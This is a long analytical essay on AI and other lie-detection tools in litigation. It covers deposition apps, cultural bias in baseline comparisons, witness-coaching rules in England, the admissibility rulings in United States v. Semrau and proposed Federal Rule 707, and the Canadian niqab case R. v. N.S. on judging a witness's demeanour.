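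This defence is reasonable, but it assumes that lawyers will keep an open mind after seeing the flag. Von Schenk and colleagues tested a similar assumption by asking 2,040 people to judge one written statement each, with a bonus for a correct answer. Without help from a lie-detection program, people called the statement a lie 19% of the time, although they knew that half the statements were false. In one version of the experiment, people could pay five pence for the program's prediction, and about a third did. When it predicted "lie", 85% of these buyers called the statement a lie.

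In another version, people who asked for a prediction but never received one made accusations 28% of the time, so the buyers were not just unusually suspicious. People who received a "lie" prediction without asking for it followed it only 40% of the time. A lawyer who has paid for a lie-detection app is more like the buyers than like this last group.

The comparison isn't exact, because the participants read a short text and could not question its author, while a lawyer can ask more questions and look for documents. The program also made people more accurate, from 46% without its prediction to 56% when everyone received it. But the experiment shows that people who seek out a machine's opinion about a lie tend to adopt it, even when the program wrongly flags almost half of true statements.

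Some decisions are also made without asking the witness anything further. After a deposition, a client might reject a settlement because the other side's main witness "scored badly". The defence also doesn't cover answers that the app fails to flag. In the deposition with 20 lies, six are among the 132 unflagged answers, and a lawyer who relies on the ratings is less likely to return to them. Outside the law, there may be no cross-examination. One early user, Ajit Bharwani, evaluates job candidates with TruthOrLie, though he told Bloomberg Government that his company doesn't rely on it completely.

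If an app flags an honest answer and the lawyer presses harder, the witness may become tense and show more of the behaviour that the app associates with lying. The lawyer could easily mistake this for confirmation that the answer was a lie. Primuth of Lexitas, who is enthusiastic about the technology, expects users to grow comfortable with it and start bypassing safeguards.

### Comparing witnesses with themselves

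Lexitas argues that its method makes cultural differences, such as norms about eye contact, "irrelevant to the scoring", because it never compares a witness with anybody else. This is partly right. A witness's behaviour during an answer can be split roughly into four parts:

behaviour = usual manner + reaction to the question + effect of lying + chance variation

Subtracting the witness's average for the day cancels out their usual manner, such as rarely making eye contact. It also cancels out any constant bias in the software, such as always rating a certain kind of face as slightly angry. This is an advantage because commercial software has rated Black basketball players as angrier than white players with similar smiles.

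The reaction to the question remains. Suppose the software measures how much of the time two honest witnesses look at the lawyer, first while they answer routine questions and then while they answer an accusation of fraud.

| | Routine questions | Accusation | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Witness A | 70% | 65% | −5 points |
| Witness B | 40% | 20% | −20 points |

Comparing each witness with themselves removes the 30-point difference in their usual eye contact. But if the software flags any drop of more than 15 points, it flags only Witness B. If people in B's culture tend to look down when someone in authority accuses them, the software is still biased against them. It could also be biased against a witness testifying in a second language, because subtracting their usual speaking speed doesn't correct for slowing down further when a question is complicated.

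There is direct evidence that culture can affect how people's language changes when they lie. Taylor, Larner and colleagues (2017), in *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others*, asked 320 people in north-west England for one true and one false written statement each, then compared each person's two statements. When lying about an experience, people of Black African background tended to use words like "I" more than in their true statements, while White British people tended to use them less. A program that treated fewer uses of "I" as a sign of lying would therefore have misread some groups, even though it compared each person only with themselves.

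These effects were small, and they disappeared when people lied about their opinions. Changes in emotional wording did not differ between the groups. The study examined written language, so it doesn't show how culture affects faces or voices. But its results indicate that comparing people with themselves can't guarantee freedom from cultural bias, contrary to what Lexitas suggests.

A more basic problem, whatever the witness's culture, is that truthful people's behaviour can also change during questioning. Police trainers have long advised interviewers to observe a suspect during small talk and look for changes once the real questions start. Ewens, Vrij and colleagues tested this advice in *Drop the Small Talk when Establishing Baseline Behaviour in Interviews*, with 243 people who either described their own job or pretended to have a different one. Everyone first answered an easy question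 truthfully. Both truth-tellers and liars then behaved differently in the main interview, and the researchers found no sign that the liars changed more.

The liars seemed to be thinking slightly harder and controlling themselves more than the truth-tellers. But that difference was averaged over the whole interview, including the opening question, which everyone answered truthfully, so it doesn't support watching for a change in behaviour. The study relied on human ratings of short answers, with £5 at stake. Software may measure behaviour more consistently than people do. The two people who rated nervousness agreed so poorly that the researchers dropped the measure.

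Lexitas uses the whole deposition as its baseline, which should be fairer than using small talk. But the questions in a deposition also vary widely. Ewens and colleagues discuss an analysis of Bill Clinton's grand jury testimony about Monica Lewinsky. Two other researchers compared his denials with his answers to basic questions in the same testimony and found that 19 of the 23 behaviours they measured differed. They took the differences as signs of deceit, but anyone would behave differently when giving their lawyer's name than when discussing an alleged affair.

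The method has two further weaknesses. Every witness gives some answers that are unusual for them, so some answer will always rank highest, even if the witness never lied. If a witness lies for most of the day, lying becomes the baseline, and the occasional honest answer may stand out.

Ewens and colleagues recommend comparing a doubtful answer with a *comparable truth*, an answer investigators know to be true that the same person gave under similar pressure. A lawyer could find such answers by using a document checker to pick out difficult questions on which the records support the witness.

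Research on comparing a speaker's statements with a truthful baseline has had mixed results. In *A comparable truth baseline improves truth/lie discrimination* (2022), true statements contained more detail than the speaker's baseline and lies contained less, but observers who had the baseline were no better at detecting lies. In *Detecting deception using comparable truth baselines* (2022), seeing a truthful baseline made observers worse at recognising true statements. Software that counts details might detect a pattern that people miss. That would be a reason to analyse the transcript more carefully, but it offers little support for measuring breathing and tremors.

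The same findings are a problem for REACT. Bond Solon interviews witnesses about a neutral topic to predict how they will behave under hostile questioning about a dispute that matters to them. If people behave differently in those two situations, a calm interview may be a poor guide to the hearing. Bond Solon also provides practice cross-examination on an invented case, which is more like a hearing.

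### What lawyers owe the witness and the other side

The American Bar Association has said that lawyers' professional duty of competence covers their use of technology. Steven Delchin, an ethics lawyer at the firm Squire Patton Boggs, told Bloomberg Government that this includes understanding a tool's data and its potential for error. To use a lie rating competently, a lawyer would at least need to know how often the app flags true answers and what kinds of people and recordings the company tested it on, and the "over 70%" figure doesn't provide either.

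It is less clear whether lawyers should tell the other side that they are using the software. Jonathan Sherman, a partner at Sterlington who has used TruthOrLie to prepare witnesses, said he would notify opposing lawyers and offer them the app. He seems to regard this as good practice, and Bloomberg Government's report mentions no rule that requires it. Lawyers do not usually have to explain how they choose their questions, and a colleague may sit beside them and pass notes about the witness's manner.

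There is still a good argument for disclosure. The software takes measurements from the other side's witness that nobody in the room could take unaided, and the witness has no chance to explain them. If the opposing lawyers know about the software, they can run it on witnesses whose honesty nobody disputes and see how often it flags them. They can also object before the questioning starts.

A witness who agrees to a filmed deposition has not agreed to let software analyse their breathing. REACT is better on consent, since the witness has to sit for an interview. Bond Solon says that only the witness, the trainer and the legal team see the results, and that the tool complies with UK data-protection law. But many witnesses work for a company involved in the case and may find it hard to refuse a request from its lawyers, who could use the report to decide whether to call them.

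### Coaching a witness in England

American lawyers may rehearse a witness's testimony, as long as they don't encourage false evidence. English law is much stricter. In *R v Momodou* (2005), the Court of Appeal allowed *familiarisation*, which teaches a witness how a hearing works and what cross-examination is like. In criminal cases, it prohibited training or coaching, which deals with the evidence itself. The court was concerned that even an honest witness may shift the emphasis of an account after learning what would sound better, and that a dishonest one will quickly work out how to improve it. According to the law firm Dechert, the rule applies equally in civil cases.

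The Court of Appeal returned to the subject in *R v FGD* (2026). The complainant in a rape trial had used an AI program to prepare for cross-examination. It produced a summary of the complainant's account of the night, followed by 24 likely questions with suggested answers. The trial judge decided that this was coaching and that a fair trial had become impossible, so he halted the case.

The Court of Appeal agreed that witnesses may not receive coaching from anyone or anything, but it reversed the decision to halt the trial. The complainant had apparently given the main account in a recorded police interview years before using the program. There was also a complete record of the AI's suggestions, which is rare when a person coaches a witness in private. A jury could compare the suggested answers with what the complainant said in court.

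Bond Solon argues that the ruling does not affect REACT, because the interview avoids the substance of the witness's evidence. This seems right under the distinction drawn in *Momodou*. But the company's summary of the "key message" of *FGD* is narrower than what the court said. The court said that all witnesses "should be firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare for giving evidence, and made no exception for neutral topics. The judges were discussing a chatbot that had supplied answers, so they may not have had a tool like REACT in mind.

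Bond Solon's technology partner, A-dapt (2023), advertises a platform called TestMyWitness, which labels a witness's delivery as "confident", "passive" or "angry" while they speak. The witness practises moving a dot on a chart to appear more composed, and lawyers can attach comments to each answer and share them for "follow-up coaching". Using the platform with an unrelated topic might pass as familiarisation, but lawyers in England could easily use it to rehearse answers about the actual dispute, which would look very much like the coaching that *Momodou* prohibits.

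Even lawful training of this kind affects demeanour evidence. If witnesses can use software to learn to look composed, a judge can infer less about their honesty from their composure. The same is true for an opponent who analyses the witness's face with a different program.

### Arbitration hearings

In arbitration, where a private tribunal decides the dispute, lawyers might use behavioural analysis without anybody noticing. Bradshaw (2023), in *Arbitration Tech Toolbox*, notes that tribunals now commonly stream hearings to remote participants. A member of one side's team could feed the video of a cross-examination into an app and message the lawyer about where to push harder. Valid.it, an app Bradshaw describes, needed only a phone and cost $29 per test.

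Bradshaw doubts that a tribunal would allow the open use of such software if the witness objected. The tribunal would have to consider the witness's privacy and right against self-incrimination under the law of the place where the arbitration is legally based. Bradshaw also cites a 2022 warning from a senior official at Britain's data-protection regulator about "half baked" technologies for detecting emotions.

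The Court of Arbitration for Sport has accepted results from an older lie detector, the polygraph, when athletes volunteered for a test to support their denial of doping, but seems to have given them little weight. The American runner Shelby Houlihan, who tested positive for a banned steroid, blamed a contaminated burrito and passed a polygraph test. In 2021 the court admitted the result, found that the examiner had phrased the questions badly, and banned her for four years. Unlike Houlihan, who chose to take the test, a witness on a video stream may not know that they are being tested.

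Bradshaw suggests that tribunals use their procedural orders to limit what the parties may do with video recordings. An order could allow software that compares the live transcript with the documents but forbid analysis of a witness's face or voice. Document checking suits large arbitrations particularly well because their case files can reach ten thousand pages, according to the Stanford project.

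The ban would be hard to enforce because a remote participant could run an app on a second screen, but hidden technology is sometimes discovered. Bristows' *Witness coaching 2.0* describes an English case in which the court rejected all of a witness's evidence after it emerged that someone had coached him through smart glasses during cross-examination.

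## United States v. Semrau and the admission of lie-detection evidence

Lawyers can use a lie detector to choose their questions without a judge's permission, but they need permission to let the jury hear the result, and American judges have usually refused. The fraud trial of Lorne Semrau, a Tennessee psychologist who offered brain scans as evidence of his honesty, produced one of the fullest explanations of why. A lawyer offering a facial-analysis score in a federal court would have to meet the same legal test that was applied to Semrau's scans.

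### Three scans

Semrau ran two companies that supplied psychiatrists to nursing homes and billed public health insurance for their visits. *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012), the appeal court's unanimous opinion, describes how the psychiatrists recorded one billing code while the companies billed for a higher-paying one. In July 2003 the government cut the Mississippi fee for the recorded code from $37 to $23. Twenty days later, one of the companies began billing there under a code that paid $45. Semrau said that the codes were confusing and that he had followed telephone advice from the insurer in good faith. Much of the case therefore depended on his intent.

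Semrau's lawyer approached Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, a company that sold lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). An fMRI scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, a sign of which parts of the brain are working harder. Laken and his colleagues had identified regions that tended to be more active when people lied. He tested Semrau and offered to testify free of charge, but acknowledged that his company could profit if courts began to admit such evidence.

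On 30 December 2009 Semrau lay in the scanner while a screen displayed questions about the case, such as whether he had used the higher code to defraud Medicare, and told him whether to answer each one with the truth or a lie. Neutral questions, such as whether he liked to swim, provided a baseline. The result of the first scan, about the billing codes, was "not deceptive". The result of the second, about separate charges over billing for tests of involuntary movement, was "deceptive". Laken thought that fatigue might have affected the second scan, so he repeated it two weeks later, in the evening and with shorter questions, and Semrau passed.

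The prosecution asked the court to exclude the fMRI lie-detection evidence. Magistrate Judge Tu Pham of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee heard two days of evidence and recommended exclusion in an *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010). The district judge adopted the recommendation on 10 June 2010, the day after the defence objected to it, according to Shen and Jones's *Brain Scans as Evidence*. A jury then convicted Semrau of three counts of fraud, and he appealed to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Tennessee and three other states. No U.S. court had previously ruled on whether a criminal jury could hear fMRI lie-detection evidence.

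### From Frye to Daubert

An early American standard for admitting scientific evidence came from a lie-detection case, *Frye v. United States* (1923). A man accused of murder wanted the jury to hear that he had passed a test based on changes in his blood pressure. The appeal court in Washington ruled the evidence inadmissible because the method had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists in its field. Many courts used this standard for decades, and some state courts still do.

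The Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Under *Daubert*, the judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable before the jury hears the expert's opinion. The Court suggested several things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
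- whether the research has gone through peer review and publication
- the known or potential error rate, and any standards that control how people use the method
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

These factors are a guide, so a method can fail one and still be admissible. Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony, also requires the expert to have applied the method reliably to the facts of the case. The party offering the evidence must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. Pham noted that judges are supposed to exclude expert testimony only in exceptional cases, since cross-examination is the usual way to attack weak evidence.

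### Why laboratory accuracy was not enough

Laken's method did well on the first two factors. Researchers had tested fMRI lie detection in the laboratory and published the results in peer-reviewed journals. Laken reported accuracy between 86% and 97%, but conceded that it had fallen to 71% in a 2009 study involving a mock act of sabotage.

The error rate was a much bigger problem. The 13 studies published up to 2008 each scanned between five and 31 people. Volunteers typically "stole" a ring or watch and answered questions about it soon afterwards, perhaps with $50 at stake. Researchers told them when to lie, so the scans may partly have measured how people carry out an instruction. Semrau answered questions about conduct six to eight years earlier, and he faced prison. He was also 63, while Laken's subjects were between 18 and 50. Laken agreed that nobody knew how well the method worked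 at Semrau's age.

Laken described a "huge false positive problem". Scans wrongly classified 60 to 70% of truthful people as liars, and in one analysis they recognised only 6% of truthful people as truthful. He used the 6% figure to discount Semrau's failed scan, saying that a "deceptive" result for someone claiming to tell the truth was accurate only 6% of the time. Peter Imrey, a statistician called by the prosecution, objected that this conclusion did not follow from the figure.

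Imrey was right. Suppose the scanner tests 100 liars and 100 truthful people, and correctly identifies all the liars but only six of the truthful people. It would classify 194 people as deceptive, of whom 100 (52%) would be lying. A failed scan would therefore be almost no evidence of whether Semrau was lying, and it wouldn't mean he was 94% likely to be honest.

With the same numbers, a passed scan would be excellent evidence, because only truthful people would pass. Laken's report called such a finding "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person". But this depends on the scanner never missing a liar. If it missed six liars in 100, half of the people who passed would be lying. Even a study in which the scanner caught all 31 liars tested could not rule out a miss rate of 9%, because a scanner with that miss rate would still catch all 31 about one time in 20.

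A single accuracy figure was not enough for the court, which recognised that describing a test's errors takes two numbers. *More on Semrau* (2012), a post on a forensic science blog, welcomed this recognition but found the opinion unclear about which error rate was which.

Pham also found no established standards for using fMRI on real suspects, and found that Laken seemed to have broken his own protocol by repeating the failed scan. None of the studies he cited had given people a second chance. If a liar has a 10% chance of passing each scan, and the chances are independent, the chance of passing at least once is 27% over three scans and more than 50% over seven. Stranch was especially troubled that the false positive problem could justify rescanning anyone until they passed.

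Some of the most damaging evidence on whether fMRI lie detection was generally accepted came from three researchers who had worked with Laken. They submitted statements supporting the defence, but in 2008 they had written that fMRI was "currently not ready to be used in real-world lie detection".

The strongest objection to the ruling is that a lie detector may never have a proven error rate in real cases, because, as Laken pointed out, nobody can independently check most denials of a serious crime. Pham anticipated this objection and wrote that fMRI might one day be admissible without such a figure if researchers tested it further, agreed on standards and came to accept it for real-world use. They could, for example, test older people and people taking medication without having to threaten anyone with prison.

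The Sixth Circuit upheld Pham's reasoning, but it asked only whether the trial court had abused its discretion, and it could not consider studies published after the hearing. The decision therefore leaves open whether a court could admit a better test. *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012), a post on Stanford Law School's website, called the ruling right "at least based on what we know now".

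### Value against prejudice

The courts also excluded the scans under Rule 403, which allows a judge to keep out relevant evidence if dangers such as misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value. Laken could say only that Semrau had been truthful "overall". When the prosecutor asked whether Semrau had answered individual questions truthfully, Laken replied that he didn't know, and he accepted that Semrau could have lied about some of the most important ones. That made the result of little use to jurors, who had to decide dozens of separate charges.

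The defence had also arranged the test without telling the prosecution, which had no chance to suggest questions or watch. Laken admitted that a bad result would never have been disclosed. This secrecy matters because a defendant can take several tests and disclose only the best. Courts often say that a defendant who takes a private test risks nothing, but this alone does not make a pass less informative, because a liar's chance of passing a single scan is the same whether or not anyone else knows about it. Private polygraph tests may have a further problem if the polygraph, which measures bodily reactions such as sweating, depends on a liar's fear of being caught.

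The remaining objection, that jurors should judge credibility themselves, would apply even to an accurate lie detector. In May 2010 a New York judge excluded Laken's evidence in a civil case because the credibility of a witness was "a matter solely for the jury". Stranch supported a similar concern with two quotations from the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), including a warning about the polygraph's "aura of infallibility".

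*Scheffer* supports this idea less than those quotations suggest. Edward Scheffer, an airman, had failed a drug test and wanted a court-martial to hear that he had passed a polygraph. Military Rule of Evidence 707 banned all polygraph evidence. Eight of the nine justices held that the ban did not violate his right to present a defence, because there was no scientific consensus that polygraphs were reliable.

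Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that lie-detection evidence could diminish the jury's role in judging credibility, but only Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justices Antonin Scalia and David Souter joined that part of his opinion. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing also for Sandra Day O'Connor, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, thought the argument went too far. He largely agreed with John Paul Stevens, the lone dissenter, that Thomas underestimated jurors. Stranch's quotations therefore come from an argument that five justices rejected. Pham had correctly attributed it to a "four-Justice plurality", but the appeal court didn't mention that only a plurality had supported it.

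The five had the better argument. Jurors regularly hear evidence that bears directly on whether someone lied, such as an email that contradicts a witness. If a lie detector were as reliable as the email, it would be strange to exclude its results for being too helpful. The concern is more persuasive when a test is weak but jurors believe it is strong, and researchers can find out whether jurors make that mistake.

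### How lie-detector evidence sways people

McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011), in *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Juror Decision-Making*, tested how lie-detection evidence affects jurors' decisions. They had 330 potential jurors read a summary of the same criminal trial. In some versions, an fMRI scanner, a polygraph or a camera that measured heat in the face indicated that the defendant was lying when he denied the crime. A control version had no lie-detection evidence.

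The fMRI evidence produced more guilty verdicts than the polygraph, the facial camera or the control version. But when the summary included a cross-examination that questioned whether fMRI lie detection was valid, guilty verdicts fell to about the control group's level.

This supports Kennedy and Stevens, with some reservations. The participants read a short summary alone, whereas real jurors watch a trial and deliberate together. The result also depends on a competent challenge, which a defendant may not be able to afford. The facial camera's weaker effect suggests face-reading software might influence jurors less than a brain scan, but the study was done well before most people had used an AI system.

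The experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, in which people judged written statements, gives a rough idea of how an algorithm might affect jurors. Jurors don't choose the evidence they hear, so they are most like the participants who received an accusation from the algorithm without requesting it. Those participants followed the accusation 40% of the time, about twice the rate at which people made accusations unaided. A weak program could therefore change many jurors' minds even if they did not consider it infallible.

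### Testing a facial-analysis score

Suppose a company sues its former finance director for fraud. In a filmed deposition, the director denies knowing about certain payments. The company's expert wants to tell the jury that software gave this denial a deception score of 80 out of 100. The table compares the score with Semrau's scans.

| *Daubert* factor | Semrau's scans | Facial score | Evidence about the facial score |
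|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Passed | Passes | Researchers have tested many similar systems |
| Peer review | Passed | Depends on the product | Some vendors cite only internal tests |
| Error rate | Failed | Fails | Recent systems average about 60% accuracy on unfamiliar recordings |
| Standards | Failed | Fails | Teams choose their own clips, thresholds and methods |
| General acceptance | Failed | Fails | Psychologists dispute the link between faces and feelings, and some developers advise against use in court |

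The company's expert would probably cite the 71% accuracy that a recent system achieved on the Real-life Trial clips, most of which show testimony. The director's lawyers could reply that guessing from the speaker's sex is almost as accurate on the same clips, and that the 71% figure is for a different program. As with Semrau's scans, nobody would know the error rate for a person like the director answering similar questions with as much at stake.

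The evidence on acceptance is also similar, since Rada Mihalcea and *LegalEye* both warned about the limits of their own systems. Judges tend to take such warnings seriously from people who believe in the technology.

The facial score would do better than the scans in two respects. It applies to a particular answer, whereas Laken could not say which answers were truthful. The opposing lawyers also attended the deposition and have the same video, so they could run the software if the vendor gave them access. A judge could require that access before considering the evidence.

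But software makes it much easier to try repeatedly for a favourable result. Semrau had to travel to Massachusetts to be scanned, while a lawyer can run a recording through several programs in an afternoon. If each program wrongly flags 30% of true answers and the programs' errors are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three will flag an honest denial. The company's expert should therefore have to disclose every program and every version of the clip that the lawyers tried.

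A lawyer could still argue that the score has some value. If a program has 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and a juror thinks there is an even chance that the director lied, a flag should raise that estimate to 60%. Evidence is relevant if it makes an important fact even slightly more or less likely, so the flag would be relevant. But a judge could reasonably exclude it under Rule 403, because a score of 80 looks like much stronger evidence than it is, and explaining the difference would take days of expert testimony.

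### Proposed Federal Rule 707

The finance director's lawyers could at least cross-examine the expert. If the company instead called an assistant who had uploaded the video and read out the score, Rule 702 might not apply, because the assistant would not be giving an expert opinion. The assistant also couldn't answer the kind of questions that led mock jurors to discount the brain scan when its expert was cross-examined.

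A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would address this gap. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) quotes the original text, which would have applied the main requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The proposed rule would admit machine evidence that met a standard of reliability. It is unrelated to the military rule in *Scheffer*, which has the same number and banned polygraph evidence however good the test was.

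The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department cast the dissenting vote. Two hearings and more than 70 written comments followed, according to the committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet, but many, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but decided not to publish it for further comment.

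The new version covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system.

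A commercial lie rating backed only by the vendor's own tests would have great difficulty meeting these criteria. Some developers cannot explain why the patterns their systems detect arise, as the makers of Silent Talker admitted. Under the note, an unexplainable process would usually count against the evidence, but the party offering it could overcome this with validation studies showing a low error rate. That seems sensible, since courts have no reason to reject a program shown to be accurate merely because nobody understands how it works.

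The rule may never take effect. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that represents corporations and defence lawyers, describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Without the rule, a judge given the assistant's evidence can apply Rule 403 or treat the score as expert opinion, but judges may reach different answers.

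### Aren't jurors even worse?

Defenders of lie-detection software can point out that jurors who don't hear the software's score will rely on their own impressions, and people average 54% accuracy at detecting lies. Victor Escalon told a Texas jury what Melissa Lucio's posture meant, although nobody had ever tested his method. It seems inconsistent to require an error rate, standards and peer-reviewed studies for software when nobody requires them of jurors.

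This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks judging credibility is a special skill of jurors that machines must not interfere with. It also has some experimental support, because the program in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment made people more accurate.

It is a weaker argument for admitting the score, because jurors have far more to go on than the people in that experiment. No experiment has established that a jury that has heard all the evidence in a trial would decide better if it also had the score. The score may not be new information. If a witness looks nervous, the jurors may distrust them for it, then hear that a program has flagged the same nervousness and take this as independent confirmation.

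The software's mistakes could also be more systematic than a jury's. Jurors have prejudices too, but twelve of them can argue about a witness, and the next jury will be made up of different people. A widely used program that misread a certain accent or facial condition would repeat the mistake in many courtrooms.

People are poor at detecting lies, but that is a better reason to warn jurors about their own impressions, or to exclude testimony like Escalon's, than to add another weak signal. It would be a good reason to use software if a program did much better than people on recordings of real witnesses, labelled as truthful or lying without relying on verdicts. Stranch accepted that this might one day happen with fMRI or "a technology not yet envisioned".

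Laken told the court that he already trusted the scans more than a jury: "I would subject myself to this over a jury any day." Semrau's scan results differed from the verdicts. The first scan indicated that he was truthful about the billing codes, but the jury convicted him on three of those counts. The second indicated that he was deceptive about the movement tests, and the jury acquitted him of every charge relating to them.

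## R. v. N.S. and the right to see a witness's face

The American judges who excluded Lorne Semrau's brain scans left the jurors to judge his honesty for themselves. Jurors do this partly by watching the witness, and in 2012 the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide how much it matters that they can see the witness's face. A woman had asked to testify with her face covered, and the men she accused said this would make their trial unfair. Their argument rested on the belief that a face helps to show whether someone is telling the truth, which is also the starting point for developers of face-reading software.

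### Three answers to one request

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. N.S.* (2012) concerned a Muslim woman, known only by her initials, who accused her uncle and cousin of sexually abusing her when she was a child. She wore a niqab, a veil that leaves only the eyes visible. In 2008 she wanted to keep it on at the preliminary inquiry, the hearing where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Judge Norris Weisman learned that she had unveiled for a driver's licence photograph, taken by a woman, and would do so for a border check. He concluded that her religious belief was "not that strong" and ordered her to remove the veil.

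Her appeals took four years, and the seven Supreme Court judges split three ways. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for four of them, told trial judges to ask four questions:

1. Would removing the niqab interfere with the witness's religious freedom?
2. Would wearing it create a serious risk to the fairness of the trial?
3. Is there a way to respect both rights?
4. If not, do the benefits of removing it outweigh the harm?

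The first question is whether the witness's belief is sincere, not how strong it is, as Weisman had asked. If the belief is not sincere, she has no religious claim and must follow the usual rule that witnesses show their faces. If it is sincere, a judge can order her to unveil only if the veil would create a serious risk to trial fairness, no accommodation would protect both rights, and the benefits of unveiling outweigh the harms. Wearing a veil while giving undisputed evidence does not make a trial unfair. A judge might consider a screen or closed-circuit television as an accommodation. If no accommodation is possible, the judge must weigh the witness's faith, and the danger that other veiled women will stop reporting crimes, against the danger of convicting an innocent person. McLachlin added that the balance favours removal when the accused could lose his liberty and the case depends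 on the witness's credibility.

Justices Louis LeBel and Marshall Rothstein wanted a simple ban on covering the face at every stage of a criminal trial. LeBel doubted that a judge could tell in advance which evidence would matter, since undisputed testimony may become important later in the trial. He also described a trial as communication among the people in the courtroom and with the public, and said that a covered face restricts it.

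Justice Rosalie Abella, dissenting alone, would have let witnesses keep the niqab on unless the face was directly relevant to the case, for example because the witness's identity was in dispute. She accepted that seeing more of a face is better than seeing less, but reasoned that a veil hides only part of a witness's demeanour, which is one part of "an imprecise measuring tool of credibility". She also pointed out that the majority's exception for undisputed evidence would rarely help a complainant in a sexual assault case, because the defence will almost always dispute her evidence, and that a veiled woman on trial might have to give up testifying in her own defence.

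### What the court knew about faces

No expert had testified on whether seeing a face helps anyone to assess a witness. The only evidence on the question was an unpublished four-page article, which suggested that untrained people cannot detect lies from facial cues. McLachlin acknowledged how little evidence there was, but she found a "strong connection" between seeing a witness's face and a fair trial, and held that courts should not abandon the idea without "compelling evidence" against it.

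Chief Justice McLachlin relied on legal practice to support the view that seeing a witness's face helps in judging testimony. Canadian law lets children testify from behind a screen, but only if the accused can still see them. Judges must consider the disadvantage of not seeing a witness before they allow testimony by audio link. Appeal courts defer to trial judges, who saw the witness. These examples show that lawyers and legislators have long believed that seeing the face matters, but not that they are right. The example of appeal courts is also nearly circular, because their deference rests largely on the same belief.

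An expert could have told the court about Bond and DePaulo's review, published six years earlier, in which people detected lies almost as well from sound alone as from sound and picture together. Seeing the part of the face that a niqab covers therefore probably helps very little in detecting lies. The experiments involved no cross-examination, so they don't settle what happens in a courtroom, but they would have been much better evidence than anything the judges had.

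The majority left room for such evidence in later cases, and McLachlin wrote that research might strengthen or weaken the arguments on either side. But the burden of proof still fell on those who doubted the tradition, whereas with new lie detectors it has fallen on those who want to use them. According to Slaw's *Using Artificial Intelligence for Demeanour Evidence*, when the same court rejected polygraph evidence in 1987, one judge called it a basic tenet of the legal system that judges and juries can assess credibility. There is a practical reason to treat human judgment and lie detectors differently, since a trial can go ahead without a polygraph but not without somebody deciding whom to believe. Still, a software company can't cite *N.S.* as evidence that faces reveal lies, because the majority assumed that they do.

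### What happened to the case

The Supreme Court sent the matter back to Weisman, who in April 2013 again ordered N.S. to remove her niqab. Global News' *Take off niqab to testify, Ontario court says* reports that he saw "no middle ground" between wearing the veil and removing it. Her lawyer, David Butt, complained that Weisman had refused to consider a substantial body of research on how badly people judge honesty from faces. If so, Weisman never properly considered the evidence that McLachlin had invited.

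N.S. decided not to appeal again. Butt proposed that she unveil in front of only the judge, the lawyers and the court staff, but the defence objected. Global News' *Woman's fight to testify in court wearing face-covering veil may be over* describes the resulting compromise, which also let the accused men see her. She testified on those terms in January 2014. According to *Sex-assault case that led to Supreme Court niqab ruling ends abruptly*, a Canadian press report reposted by Middle East Forum, members of the public watched from another room on a video feed that showed only the back of her head.

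A judge sent the case to trial, but later that year prosecutors withdrew the charges, citing "additional material" and no reasonable prospect of conviction. A defence lawyer said the evidence at the inquiry, including that of other witnesses, supported the view that the allegations were fabricated. Butt said N.S. was extremely disillusioned because no court would consider her allegations on their merits. After six years of argument over whether the defence needed to see her face, there is no way to tell whether seeing it helped, because there was no verdict and prosecutors did not say they had learned anything from seeing her face.

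### Judges who distrust demeanour

Many judges share Abella's doubts. She quoted a 1973 paper by an English judge, Justice MacKenna, who did not trust himself to judge a witness's honesty from manner or tone of voice. A hesitant witness might be careful or inventing a story, and an emphatic one might be sincere or acting. MacKenna relied on such signs as little as he could and compared the testimony with undisputed facts. In 1952 British Columbia's appeal court had warned that justice would depend on "the best actors in the witness box" if judges relied on the appearance of sincerity.

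Abella also listed some signs that trial judges have relied on in finding a witness credible, including anger, frustration, modesty, a cheerful attitude, a kind manner and normal breathing. These signs are so varied that a judge who already believes a witness can find one in almost anyone's behaviour to justify that belief.

Ontario's appeal court has overturned decisions that relied too heavily on demeanour. Slaw describes one, *R. v. Rhayel*, in which the trial judge gave too much weight to a person's demeanour in a videotaped statement. The appeal judges warned that people often mistake sincerity for truthfulness, and that culture, stereotypes and the pressure of a courtroom affect how a witness appears. In another, *R. v. Hemsworth*, the trial judge criticised how the accused spoke without knowing how he normally spoke.

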